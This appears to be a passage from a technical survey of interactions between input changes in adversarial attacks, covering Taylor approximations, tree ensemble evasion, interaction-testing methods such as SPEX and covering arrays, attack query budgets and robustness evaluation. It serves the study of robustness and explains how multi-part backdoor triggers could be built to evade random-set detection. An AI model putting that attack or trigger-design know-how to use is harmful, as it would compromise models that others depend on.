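In their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues derive a compact formula for the total interaction in a perturbation. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the input numbers, $g$ the gradient of the loss, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, all at the original input. Then

$$\sum_{i,j} \bar I(i,j) \approx \delta^\top H \delta, \qquad f(\Omega) \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

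The sum counts every pair twice. It also includes each feature's own curvature, $H_{ii}\delta_i^2$, which is not an interaction. The formula assumes that a second-order Taylor expansion describes the loss well and that the perturbation does not switch many of the network's units on or off.

Doubling every change doubles $g^\top\delta$ but quadruples $\delta^\top H\delta$. The number of changes matters too, because 10 changes form 45 pairs and 100 changes form 4,950. Suppose each change has a single effect of 0.1 and each pair has an interaction of 0.001:

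| Changes | Sum of single effects | Sum of interactions | Interactions' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.95 | 33% |
| 100, each twice as large | 20 | 19.8 | 50% |

(The last row ignores each feature's own curvature.)

The ranking is correct in this example because every pair of features interacts equally. When interactions differ between pairs, larger steps make ranking errors more likely, because they increase the differences between interactions more than the differences between first-order effects.

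The same approximation explains why multi-step attacks produce larger interactions. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in which moving the input changes the slope only along that same direction, at a rate $\lambda$. If a multi-step attack takes very many tiny steps with a total step size of $\beta$, it moves along this direction by

$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda} - 1}{\lambda}$$

times the initial slope, compared with $\beta$ times for a single step. When $\beta\lambda = 2$, the multi-step attack moves 3.2 times as far, and that direction contributes about ten times as much to the sum of interactions. When $\lambda = 0$, the two attacks move equally far.

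Zhang and colleagues also prove that $\delta^\top H\delta$ is never negative for the usual classification loss, but this does not show that rankings fail. If no ReLU switches on or off, all the curvature comes from converting the network's raw scores into a loss. As the section on assumptions explained, this conversion can make the ranking fail only when there are more than two classes. Wang and colleagues' 2020 measurements used raw scores and so avoided the softmax, though the strongest wrong class could still change as they added patches.

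### Pixels that work in groups

If interactions are strong within groups of pixels and weak between them, an attacker could rank the groups instead of the pixels, because testing a whole group at once also measures the effect of the interactions inside it. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such groups in a finished perturbation.

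Their method uses the Shapley value, which is the average effect that a change adds over all the orders in which an attacker could make the changes. In the example with three changes, the Shapley values are 3.5, 2.5 and 2, which sum to the joint effect of 8. For a group of neighbouring pixels, the method compares the Shapley value of the group as one unit with the sum of its members' separate values. A large difference in either direction indicates strong interactions. The method starts with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, merges sets of four neighbouring blocks that interact strongly, and repeats this with the larger groups.

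The groups did not match recognisable parts of the pictures. In a photograph of a girl, one group covered her neck, her hair and other areas. An attacker therefore can't rely on what the picture shows to guess which pixels belong together.

For networks trained to resist attacks, 79% to 90% of the groups lay mainly on the foreground object, compared with 56% to 69% for networks trained in the ordinary way.

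This does not show that perturbations divide naturally into independent parts. Wang and colleagues used a relative threshold for merging, set in the first round so that a fifth of the candidate groups would pass, so the method would find groups in almost any perturbation. It also tested only neighbours, so it would miss interactions between distant pixels. And it needs a successful perturbation to start from, which an attacker still choosing which pixels to change doesn't have.

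Testing neighbours first is still reasonable. Wang, Ren and colleagues noted in their 2020 work on transfer that interactions are usually much stronger between adjacent patches than between others. This fits Croce and Hein's suggestion that attacks gain from brightening one pixel and darkening the one next to it, a gain that tests of single pixels miss.

### What a negative interaction means

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, studied the sign of interactions between image patches. They masked different sets of patches and recorded the log-odds of the correct class. A positive interaction means two patches shown together support the correct class more than their separate effects would suggest.

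The experiment used 50 images for each kind of misclassification, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image, and 100 contexts per pair. On ResNet-18, ordinary images that the network misclassified had much the same interactions as images it classified correctly. Adversarial images differed sharply, with strongly negative interactions when at least 80% of the other patches were visible. On Swin-T, a Vision Transformer (a transformer that processes an image as patches), the interactions in adversarial images shifted only slightly.

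This sign has to be reversed for a deletion ranking. Suppose that either of two patches is enough to give the correct class a score of 1, and that the score is 0 with neither. Showing the patches has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Removing one patch doesn't lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction between the removals, measured as a drop in score, is +1. When visible patches interact negatively, deleting them one at a time therefore understates the effect of deleting them together.

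On ResNet-18, deletion scores may be less reliable on an image that an attack has already altered than on the original. Rescoring after each change would account for earlier changes, but each new score would still come from deleting a single patch. Sumiyasu and colleagues did not test this in an adversarial search, and sparse image attacks usually recolour pixels instead of masking patches.

Their transfer results also suggest that no single rule holds for all networks. Adversarial images with higher interactions in nearly complete images transferred better if they were made on ResNet-18, but worse if they were made on Swin-T. The ResNet-18 result does not directly contradict the negative correlation that Wang, Ren and colleagues found, because they measured interactions between parts of the perturbation, not parts of the image.

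### Changes that work only together

Decision trees show the AND pattern most clearly. A tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether pixel 5 is brighter than 0.5, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf that contains a number. A tree ensemble adds the numbers from many trees and predicts a class from the total. If a leaf requires pixels 5 and 9 to be bright and both are dark, brightening only one of them will not get the input to that leaf.

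Small changes to a feature usually have no effect on a tree-based model's output, which stays constant until the feature crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to rank features. Testing full changes works better, but a leaf several splits deep can depend on that many features at once.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score from a tree ensemble is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, like the one Lei and colleagues proved for text attacks. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which every clause must be true. Each clause becomes a tree that returns 1 if the clause is true, and minus the number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, satisfying all of them gives a total of 13, but satisfying 12 gives 12 − 13 = −1. Single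 changes affect this score, but a change that makes one clause true can make another false, so the value of each change depends on the others.

Real tree ensembles were still easy to fool. In a test on handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues computed the smallest change that would fool each model. Boosted trees and random forests, the two main types of tree ensemble, were consistently more fragile than the other models, which included logistic regression and a deep neural network. Strong interactions can therefore make the best attack hard to find even when good attacks are common. Kantchelian and colleagues used their faster, approximate attack, which adjusts one feature at a time, to generate more than 11 million altered inputs for training a more robust model.

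*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) shows how moving one feature at a time can weaken a search. Its searches start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original input, keeping only moves that preserve the misclassification. One version moves a single feature past its nearest threshold. The recommended version moves a single tree to a different leaf, which may require changing several features together. A slower version tries a much larger set of leaves.

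The table gives the average distance from the original for 500 test inputs on boosted trees. Smaller is better.

| Data | One feature at a time | One leaf at a time | Wider leaf search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.229 | 0.108 | 0.081 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

On MNIST, the search that moved one feature at a time stopped more than twice as far from the original as the search by leaves. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reason with a two-feature example. Moving either feature alone towards the original restores the correct class, so the search stops, even though moving both together would reach a closer adversarial input. On HIGGS, the difference was small, so the effect of ignoring joint moves depends heavily on the data and the model.

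Searching by leaves, the better unit, also added little time. The leaf search took 0.105 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 0.069 for the feature search and 2.37 for the wider leaf search. In a separate MNIST test with a different distance measure, the full leaf attack found changes about twice as large as the smallest possible, but took 0.237 seconds instead of the exact method's 375.

These searches check the model again after each change, so they do not test a fixed ranking. But a ranking made by measuring each feature once, on its own, would give even less information about which features need to change together.

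### Hidden triggers with several parts

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A tester can look for a one-word trigger by adding words to ordinary texts one at a time. But if the trigger has several parts and works only when all are present, adding any one of them may change nothing.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 30,000 single additions to test, about 450 million pairs, and 4.5 trillion sets of three. A ranking could shorten this search only if the words in a combination have some effect on their own. They may, since a network need not learn a perfect AND, which responds only when every word is present, but a tester can't count on it.

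Deleting words one at a time easily detects an AND trigger, which needs all of its parts, if the tester happens to have a text that contains the whole trigger. Deleting any one part then switches the behaviour off and changes the output. Deletion fails if the text contains more parts than the trigger needs. For example, if a text contains three trigger words and any two are enough, deleting one leaves the behaviour on, so all three words get a deletion score of zero.

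A detector that measures something other than the model's output can also miss a trigger with several parts. For example, a detector might remove each word in turn and check whether the text becomes more natural. A single odd word would stand out, but if there are several, the text may still look unnatural after each removal, so no one word may stand out.

### Words whose importance depends on others

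A redundant word's deletion score depends on which other words remain. In the earlier review that calls a film "wonderful" and "touching", both words start with scores near zero, but deleting either one sharply raises the other's score.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) uses deletion scores, or gradient estimates of them, to choose which words to cut from the input. The models kept their original predictions and lost little confidence on drastically shortened texts, which people in crowdsourced tests found nonsensical.

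The drops in the model's output from removing words one after another must add up to the total drop from the full text to an empty one. If removing nearly all the words barely lowers the output, the few that remain must account for most of the total drop. The model may have relied on those few words from the start, in which case their deletion scores were already high in the full text. Or the other words may have provided the same evidence, in which case the remaining words' scores rose as the others were removed. Only the second case involves interactions. The two cases can be distinguished by comparing the final words' scores in the full text with their scores in the shortened one.

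### Negation and cancellation

Tsang and colleagues give "not good" and "not bad" as examples of word interactions in sentiment analysis. They also describe the simplest model that can represent such an interaction, a weighted sum with a product term. For example, let $x$ be 1 if "good" is present and $z$ be 1 if "not" is present, and let the score for positive sentiment be

$$2x - 0.5z - 3xz = (2 - 3z)\,x - 0.5z$$

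The right-hand side shows that adding "good" raises the score by 2 in a text without "not", but lowers it by 1 in a text with "not".

Suppose an attacker wants to make "not good" look positive by deleting words. The starting score is −1.5. Deleting "not" raises it to 2, a gain of 3.5, and deleting "good" raises it to −0.5, a gain of 1. Deleting both raises it only to 0, a gain of 1.5, so the interaction is −3. One-shot combination with two changes would delete both words and gain less than half as much as deleting "not" alone.

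Negation makes the ranking wrong when the attack adds, removes or replaces a negation but continues to use the old scores. If the negation stays in place, the scores already reflect it, because the attacker measured each single effect with "not" in the text. Attacks that must preserve meaning usually can't make such changes, so negation probably causes them less trouble than redundant words do. It matters more for attacks that may delete words, such as the 2025 version of BeamAttack.

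### Which models are closer to additive?

Logistic regression is exactly additive on the log-odds scale. An ensemble of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, is also exactly additive on that scale because each stump depends on one feature. An attacker can therefore find the best change to each feature separately and take the top $k$. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh cite a 2019 result that the smallest input change needed to fool a stump ensemble can be computed efficiently, unlike in the general problem for trees. In deeper trees, the depth limits the size of interactions. A leaf at depth three depends on at most three features, so an ensemble of depth-three trees has no interaction among four or more features beyond combinations of smaller ones.

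Additivity makes a good attack easier to find by ranking, but it doesn't determine how large the attack has to be, so additive models are not necessarily easier to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues mention the hypothesis that deep networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear around each input. Yet tree ensembles, which are far from linear, were more fragile in their tests.

A neural network's size alone is a poor predictor of how strongly its input features interact. In Wang, Ren and colleagues' tests with the standard multi-step attack, ResNet-152 had more than twice the average interaction of the shallower ResNet-34, but DenseNet-201 had less than the shallower DenseNet-121. Training methods may also matter, since the same paper cites a proof that dropout weakens interactions.

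Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to maximise its loss within a small limit, could make the network closer to additive within that limit. If it makes the loss more nearly linear around each input, then $H$ is smaller there, and so are the interactions. The 2022 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues gives some support for this with a proof, under simplifying assumptions like those above, that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks have smaller interactions. Moon and colleagues found that greedy search did about as well as a strong gradient attack on an adversarially trained network, which is also consistent with smaller interactions. Neither result measures how well a one-time ranking would work.

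Any such benefit may not extend to changes much larger than those in training. If training limits each pixel's change to 8/255 of the brightness range, an attack that turns a black pixel white makes a change about 32 times as large. Under the second-order approximation, the interaction between two such pixels, relative to their first-order effects, would also be about 32 times as large as it is at the training limit. However, an attack on a few pixels has far fewer pairs that can interact.

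## How can interactions be tested without trying every combination?

If an attacker has 50 possible changes to an input, there are 1,225 pairs of changes, 19,600 triples and about $10^{15}$ sets in all, so testing every set is infeasible. But a few well-chosen queries can show whether interactions matter, and a few hundred can often show which changes interact.

| Test | New queries |
|---|---|
| Original input, and each change alone | 51 |
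| Top 2, 3, 5 and 10 changes together | 4 |
| All other changes again, after the top one | 49 |
| Random sets of changes | 300–600 |
| Every pair | 1,225 |
| Every triple | 19,600 |

### Compare the joint effect with the sum

Once the attacker has tested every change alone, one more query measures the joint effect of the top $k$. If the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects, the changes are redundant or partly cancel, and if it is larger, they reinforce each other. Log-odds are best for this comparison because probabilities can show interactions that come only from the scale.

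A single comparison can mislead because positive and negative interactions cancel. Repeating it for several values of $k$ helps show which changes interact. If the joint effect is 98% of the sum for the top three changes and 60% for the top five, the fourth or fifth change probably overlaps with another. Each comparison covers only the top $k$ changes, so in the earlier example with A, B, C and D, it would show that A and B overlap, but not that C and D work well together.

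Marco Ancona and colleagues introduced a related measure, sensitivity-n, in 2017 to judge methods that score features. Scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ satisfy sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} s_i$$

The individual effects of $n$ features always sum to their joint effect when $n = 1$, but they do so for every $n$ only if the independence assumption holds. To test this, researchers draw random sets of $n$ features and compute the correlation between the summed individual effects and the measured joint effects. Testing 100 sets at each of three sizes takes 300 queries.

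The correlation would still be perfect in the earlier case where every joint effect is 70% of the sum, because a constant factor doesn't affect a correlation. This test is weak for an attacker because random sets contain mostly unimportant features. Only about 7% of random sets of five include two or more of the top five changes, so the correlation could be high even if the best changes interfere with each other.

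### Score the changes again after one of them

The next test is to make the top-ranked change and score the other 49 again. Subtracting each change's single effect from its new gain gives its interaction with the top change. If the leading changes keep their places, the old ranking is probably safe to use for at least the second choice, since reshuffling near the bottom doesn't affect the attack.

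Repeating this with each of the top five changes takes 235 queries and tests every pair that includes at least one of them. Using the top ten takes 445 queries. Pairs in which both changes rank lower remain untested.

Noise becomes a problem as the number of pairs grows. Tsang and colleagues warn that methods that test each combination separately can produce false positives. If an attacker tests all 1,225 pairs at the usual 5% significance level and none of them interacts, about 61 will still appear to interact. This is a bigger problem for a language model whose answers vary from run to run than for a classifier that always returns the same score for the same input. The simplest remedy is to measure the apparent interactions again with new queries.

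### Fit an additive model to random sets

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies scoring methods by the sets of features they describe accurately. Some describe sets with at most one feature missing, others describe sets with at most one feature present, and a third group approximates all sets. The paper covers how much each feature improves a model's predictions over a whole dataset, but the classification also suits changes to one input. With 50 features, one-at-a-time testing is exact for the 51 sets with at most one change, out of about $10^{15}$ possible sets.

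Random sets sample the rest. As in ContextCite, the attacker draws sets that include each change with a probability of one half, here a few hundred of them, and fits one weight per change by regression. The attacker keeps some sets out of the fit and uses them to compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \hat f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted model and $\bar f$ the average score. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average.

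The remaining error measures interactions because any function of on/off changes is a sum of terms, one for each set $T$ of changes:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform for on/off inputs. The numbers $F(T)$ are its coefficients, and those for sets of two or more changes represent interactions. Across all possible sets $S$, the terms are uncorrelated, so the best additive fit keeps the terms for single changes and misses all the others. It therefore has

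$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_{|T|=1} F(T)^2}{\sum_{|T|\ge 1} F(T)^2}$$

Noise in the scores and a shortage of data also add error. Running some queries twice shows how much of it is noise.

If two changes have an effect of 1 together and none alone, the additive fit has an $R^2$ of 67%. The $R^2$ falls to 43% for three changes that only work together, and to 16% for five. The fit still gives each change in the pair a weight of ½ and each change in the triple a weight of ¼, so testing random sets can identify the members of an AND pattern, unlike testing one change at a time.

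*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports how well additive models fit real models. The table shows the average $R^2$ for inputs of 32 to 63 features. The features are words in the first two tasks and sentences in the third.

| Task and model | Best additive fit | With every pair added |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| DROP (questions needing arithmetic or sorting), Llama 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
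| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts), Llama 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

These figures are much less favourable to additive models than Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results. But those results mainly concern rankings, and a model with an $R^2$ of 0.45 may get rankings right often enough. The two teams also scored the answers on different scales.

A poor fit can also come from the choice of additive score. Kang and colleagues tested SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, on the same film reviews. Its $R^2$ was −0.25, which is worse than always guessing the average, while another additive fit reached 0.68 for the same model. A test for interactions should therefore take its weights from a regression on the random sets themselves.

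Random sets contain about 25 changes, but an attacker may be allowed only five, and interactions among 25 changes may not matter in sets that small. Drawing sets of five solves this but makes interacting pairs hard to find, because a given pair appears in fewer than 1% of those sets, compared with a quarter of the larger sets.

### Factorial designs and their shortcuts

Random sets can substitute for the factorial designs that Fisher recommended, and they need fewer runs. Factorial designs measure interactions and also reduce the effect of noise. With three factors, a full design has eight runs. Each factor is on in four runs and off in the other four, so its effect is the difference between two averages of four measurements. One-at-a-time testing has only four settings but needs four runs at each, or 16 in total, to estimate the effects with the same precision.

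Testing every combination of 50 factors is impossible, so experimenters test only a fraction of them, which makes some effects indistinguishable. Suppose B and C raise the outcome by 1 when both are on, and A does nothing. An experimenter with four runs might test A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together, which gives outcomes of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average outcome is ½ with A on and 0 with A off. A appears to have the same effect as B and C because this design mixes the effect of A with the interaction between B and C.

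Plackett–Burman designs test a very small fraction of the possible combinations. They can score 50 changes in 52 runs, almost as few as testing each change alone. *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments* (Meyer and Box, 1992) shows that the usual analysis of such designs can miss interactions and the important factors involved in them. The risk is greatest when the number of runs is not a power of two, as with 52. Meyer and Box instead calculate the probability that each factor matters, allowing for interactions.

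### Learning the interactions from a small network

Neural interaction detection replaces the additive model with a small neural network. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, query a model on 6,000 versions of an input with random features switched off. They train the network on 5,000 of the results and keep the rest for tuning and testing. One version looks for features with large weights into the same hidden unit, because features in such a network usually interact through a shared unit. Another uses smooth activation functions and computes the second derivative of the network's output with respect to each pair of features. Neither version needs more queries to the original model.

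Both versions produce a ranked list of candidate interactions. Tsang and colleagues decide how many to keep by adding them to a linear regression one by one until its predictions stop improving. They also ran the method on 1,000 inputs to models that predict ad clicks and counted how often each interaction reappeared, since one that recurs often is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

For 50 on/off features, 6,000 queries is almost five times as many as it would take to measure every pair directly. The network is worth using only when interactions among more than two features matter, or when there are so many features that testing every pair would take even more queries.

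### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX looks for the large Fourier coefficients directly. It relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the coefficients are large. The search has three parts:

1. SPEX queries a structured family of sets, chosen so that the coefficients fall into a small number of bins. The results reveal only the total in each bin, but if large coefficients are rare, most bins contain at most one.
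2. It queries the same family again with some changes flipped, so that a change that was on is now off and vice versa. Flipping one change reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it. For the pair of changes 3 and 7, flipping change 3 reverses the sign, but flipping both leaves it as it was. The pattern of signs over many repeats identifies the set.
3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave another one alone in its bin, and continues until it finds no more.

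The flips come from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message sent over a noisy line. For 50 changes, the method needs 36 repeats. The mixing in the first part is the same problem that spoils fractional designs, but here the flips make it reversible.

With 50 features, SPEX takes 1,728, 6,912 or 27,648 queries, depending on the number of bins. Even the smallest of these is more than testing every pair would take. But SPEX can also find interactions among three, four or five features, and there are almost 2.4 million sets of up to five. The number of queries also grows slowly as features are added. With 1,000 features, SPEX takes at most 43,008 queries, compared with 499,500 to test every pair.

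In its most compute-intensive setting, SPEX reached an $R^2$ of 0.93, 0.58 and 0.57 on the three tasks in the table. This was about as accurate as a regression that included every pair, and much more accurate than the additive fits. On reviews of more than 1,000 words, where the regression with every pair was impractical, SPEX reached 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the best additive fit.

Kang and colleagues also tested a puzzle in which a runaway trolley heads away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The puzzle's last sentence adds that pulling it may cause physical strain. Llama 3.2 answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave positive scores to most words around "pulling" and "lever", as if the sentence helped the model answer correctly, while SPEX gave many words in the sentence negative scores. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is one puzzle,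 but it shows that additive scores can wrongly predict whether deleting several words together will raise or lower accuracy.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieves an equally accurate fit with about a tenth of the queries. It queries random sets, fits an ensemble of boosted trees to the results, and reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees. For 50 features, the query counts tested work out to about 560 to 2,260. Across four datasets, the fits were on average 15% to 25% more accurate than additive ones.

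The ProxySPEX paper also compares the methods on a task close to the attacker's: choosing a fixed number of features to remove together so that the model's output changes as much as possible. The additive model picks the features with the largest weights, much like one-shot combination. ProxySPEX searches its fitted model for the best set without further queries, and the sets it chose changed the output over 20% more than the additive model's. This comparison used masking, so an attacker with real replacements would have to fit that model to those replacements instead.

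ProxySPEX works best when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for three features comes with large coefficients for some of the pairs and single features among them. A tree begins by splitting on one feature, and there is little to guide that choice if the relevant feature has no effect on average. When Butler and colleagues tested an artificial function made only of five-way terms, the trees did poorly. SPEX doesn't need a hierarchy, but it can fail if there are too many large coefficients.

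### Do interactions involve the strongest features?

If the features that work in combination also rank high individually, an attacker can skip most of the pairs. With 50 features, testing only the pairs within the top ten takes 45 queries instead of 1,225. Testing every pair that includes at least one top-ten feature takes 445.

Statisticians call this regularity heredity. Tsang and colleagues trace one version to Hamada and Wu, who argued in 1992 that an interaction is important only if at least one of its variables is important alone. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) measures such regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Besides heredity, it covers sparsity, meaning that few effects are large, and hierarchy, meaning that interactions tend to be smaller than single effects. These regularities are plausible in engineering,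 where a factor that has no effect alone will often have none in combination either. They would favour a joint search within a shortlist, such as Lei and colleagues' search over five words.

For neural networks, the best evidence is from Butler and colleagues. They took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and found the largest Fourier coefficients with SPEX, which does not assume a hierarchy. For each one, they removed one feature from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

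This supports a shortlist based on testing random sets of changes more than one based on testing each change alone. A Fourier coefficient for one feature reflects its average effect across all settings of the other features. In a pure AND pattern of two changes, the coefficients for each change and for the pair all have a size of ¼, so the pattern counts as hierarchical. But a one-at-a-time ranking would leave both changes off the shortlist because neither has an effect alone.

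Heredity is also a pattern found in systems that nobody designed to defeat the test, and it may not hold in others. Someone who plants a backdoor with a three-word trigger can train the model to behave normally on texts that contain only one or two of the words, which removes the effects of single words and pairs. A developer who fixes every failure caused by a single change may leave only failures that require several changes.

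A random-set test can still find the three-word trigger if all three words are among the 50 candidates, since an eighth of the sets contain all of them. But an adversary could evade this test with a four-part trigger that works only when exactly two parts are present. Adding a part turns the behaviour on when one other part is present and off when two are, and these cases are equally common in random sets. Each part therefore has no effect alone and an average effect of zero. Only tests of pairs or larger sets would find the trigger.

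### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem when settings cause a failure only in combination. They use covering arrays, which are lists of tests that include every combination of values for every set of $t$ settings. One test can cover many combinations at once, so for 50 on/off features, nine tests are enough to cover all four combinations of every pair.

One such list has every feature off in the first test. Each feature is then on in five of the remaining eight tests, and no two features have the same five. There are 56 ways to choose five tests from eight, which is enough for 50 features. Any two groups of five share at least one test, so every pair of features is on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each feature in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off.

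Larger combinations take more tests, but far fewer than the number of combinations. The figures below show how many random tests are needed before the expected number of missed on/off patterns falls below one.

| Features in combination | Possible sets | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 90 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 235 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 568 |
| 6 | 15,890,700 | 1,317 |

How large $t$ should be depends on how many factors real failures involve, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied from 1999 to 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in the web server NIST studied, single values caused about 40% of failures and pairs caused another 30%. Including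 those, combinations of three or fewer values caused almost 90%. NIST (2016) knew of no failure that involved more than six factors.

The limit of six factors may partly reflect how people find failures, because a failure that needs ten could easily go unnoticed. An earlier NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, described the evidence as not conclusive. The evidence also comes from ordinary programs, in which a few explicit conditions often determine what happens. A neural network's output can depend on many features at once, as with Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish prompts.

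Covering arrays work best when the correct answer stays the same whatever the other features are. They suit tests of prompt formats, because changes to punctuation and spacing should not affect the answer, however many the tester makes. They also suit searches for two-part triggers. Nine tests would expose any two-word trigger among 50 candidate words, provided that the other words don't disable it. The tester can then remove words from the failing text one at a time, putting back any whose removal stops the failure, until only the trigger is left.

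They suit ordinary text attacks less well. Each of the eight tests in the example changes about 31 words on average, and changing that many words in a review may change its correct label. If the attacker can make only five changes, each test covers ten pairs, so covering all 1,225 pairs takes at least 123 tests, which is still only about a tenth as many as testing each pair separately.

### How to spend 1,000 queries

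Suppose an attacker needs to raise the log-odds of the wrong class by 4, using at most 1,000 queries and five of 50 possible word swaps. The search might go as follows, with invented numbers.

Testing the original text and each single swap takes 51 queries. The top five swaps have individual effects of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to 4.3. One more query with all five swaps applied shows a gain of only 3.4, so some of their effects overlap.

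The attacker applies the first swap and scores the others again, which takes 49 queries. Swap 2 now adds 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the other effects barely change. The attacker replaces swap 2 with swap 6, which has a single effect of 0.5. The single effects now sum to 3.8, and a query gives a joint effect of 3.7. The replacement removes the overlap, but the joint effect is still too small for the attack to succeed.

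The top ten swaps form 45 pairs, and the attacker has already measured the nine that include swap 1. Testing the other 36 shows that swaps 4 and 9 together gain 0.7 more than the sum of their single effects. Swap 9 alone gains only 0.3, so the original ranking gave the attacker no reason to choose it. The predicted gain from combining swaps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 is 4.3, and the attacker measures 4.2 with a final query. The attack succeeds after 139 queries.

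If the shortlist had contained no useful pair, the attacker would next query 600 random sets. They could fit an additive model and boosted trees to 500 of the sets, then compare the two models' predictions on the other 100. If the trees predict better, the attacker can use them to propose sets of five and test the proposals with the roughly 260 queries left. Otherwise, it makes more sense to finish a greedy search, since the first two rounds are already complete and the other three take at most 141 queries.

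With 1,300 queries, the attacker could measure every pair from the start, without assuming that a useful pair includes a strong single change. With only 100, the attacker could run the single tests and one or two joint tests, but not a full round of rescoring. The remaining queries would then be more useful in a fixed-order search, which at least tests each new swap in the altered text.

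## What does a failed search say about robustness?

If a search finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm the weakness by running the model on it, but if the search finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about attacks in general and adds that it isn't unusual for an attack to fail.

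The same asymmetry applies to robust accuracy. A model's worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every permitted combination of changes. An attack tries only some of those combinations, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy that a better search can lower but not raise.

If a failed one-at-a-time search queried every permitted change alone, it proves only that no single change makes the model fail. With 50 possible changes, testing every pair would take another 1,225 queries. Testing random sets supports only a statistical claim. If 600 random sets of five changes all leave the prediction correct, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.5% of such sets would break it. But an attacker needs only one set that works, and with 2,118,760 sets of five, more than 10,000 could still do so.

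A model can also look robust because changing one feature at a time reveals nothing, as with the AND pattern or defensive distillation. The ranking is then close to arbitrary, so the attack can fail even if the model is not robust.

### Four attacks on the same networks

Croce and Hein ran four attacks on MNIST networks trained in different ways. Each attack could change at most 15 pixels, and the table shows the percentage of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly. The L2 limit in the third row caps the overall size of a change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

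| Network trained against | Pointwise | SparseFool | Joint gradient attack | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 25.6 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Small changes to all pixels | 1.6 | 96.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Changes within an L2 limit | 73.0 | 85.0 | 34.0 | 55.4 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 55.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 | 39.8 |

Someone who tested the second network with SparseFool alone would have thought it almost immune, since its accuracy on unaltered images was 98.5%. CornerSearch, which samples combinations from a ranking of single-pixel changes, fooled it on every image. The two attacks that use gradients did badly on this network, while the two that only query it did well. Its gradients probably predicted the effect of a large change poorly, whereas CornerSearch measures that effect directly.

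The third network's accuracy was 55.4% under CornerSearch and 34.0% under the joint gradient attack. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 34.0%, so the CornerSearch result overstated it by at least 21 points. Interactions between pixels may explain part of this gap, but the attacks also differ in other ways. For example, the gradient attack can use any shade of grey, while CornerSearch uses only black and white.

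An evaluator with both attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives both. Croce and Hein's totals don't show how many images survived both. For the third network, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 34%.

CornerSearch was the strongest of the four on all the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, with a limit of ten pixels. Later attacks did much better. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, present a gradient attack that keeps a score for every pixel, updates the scores using the gradient at the altered image, and changes the pixels with the highest scores. If the selection stops changing, it starts again from random scores. They combined this attack with a tuned version of Sparse-RS, the random search described earlier, and allowed 20 pixels. On one network trained against L2 changes, CornerSearch left 43.3% accuracy and the combination left 10.2%. Across ten networks that others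 had trained against changes to many pixels, CornerSearch's figure was 15 to 33 points higher than the combination's. (CornerSearch was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 images.)

Both attacks in the combination were necessary, because Sparse-RS was stronger on networks trained against small changes to all pixels and the gradient attack was stronger on those trained against L2 changes.

### Checking every combination

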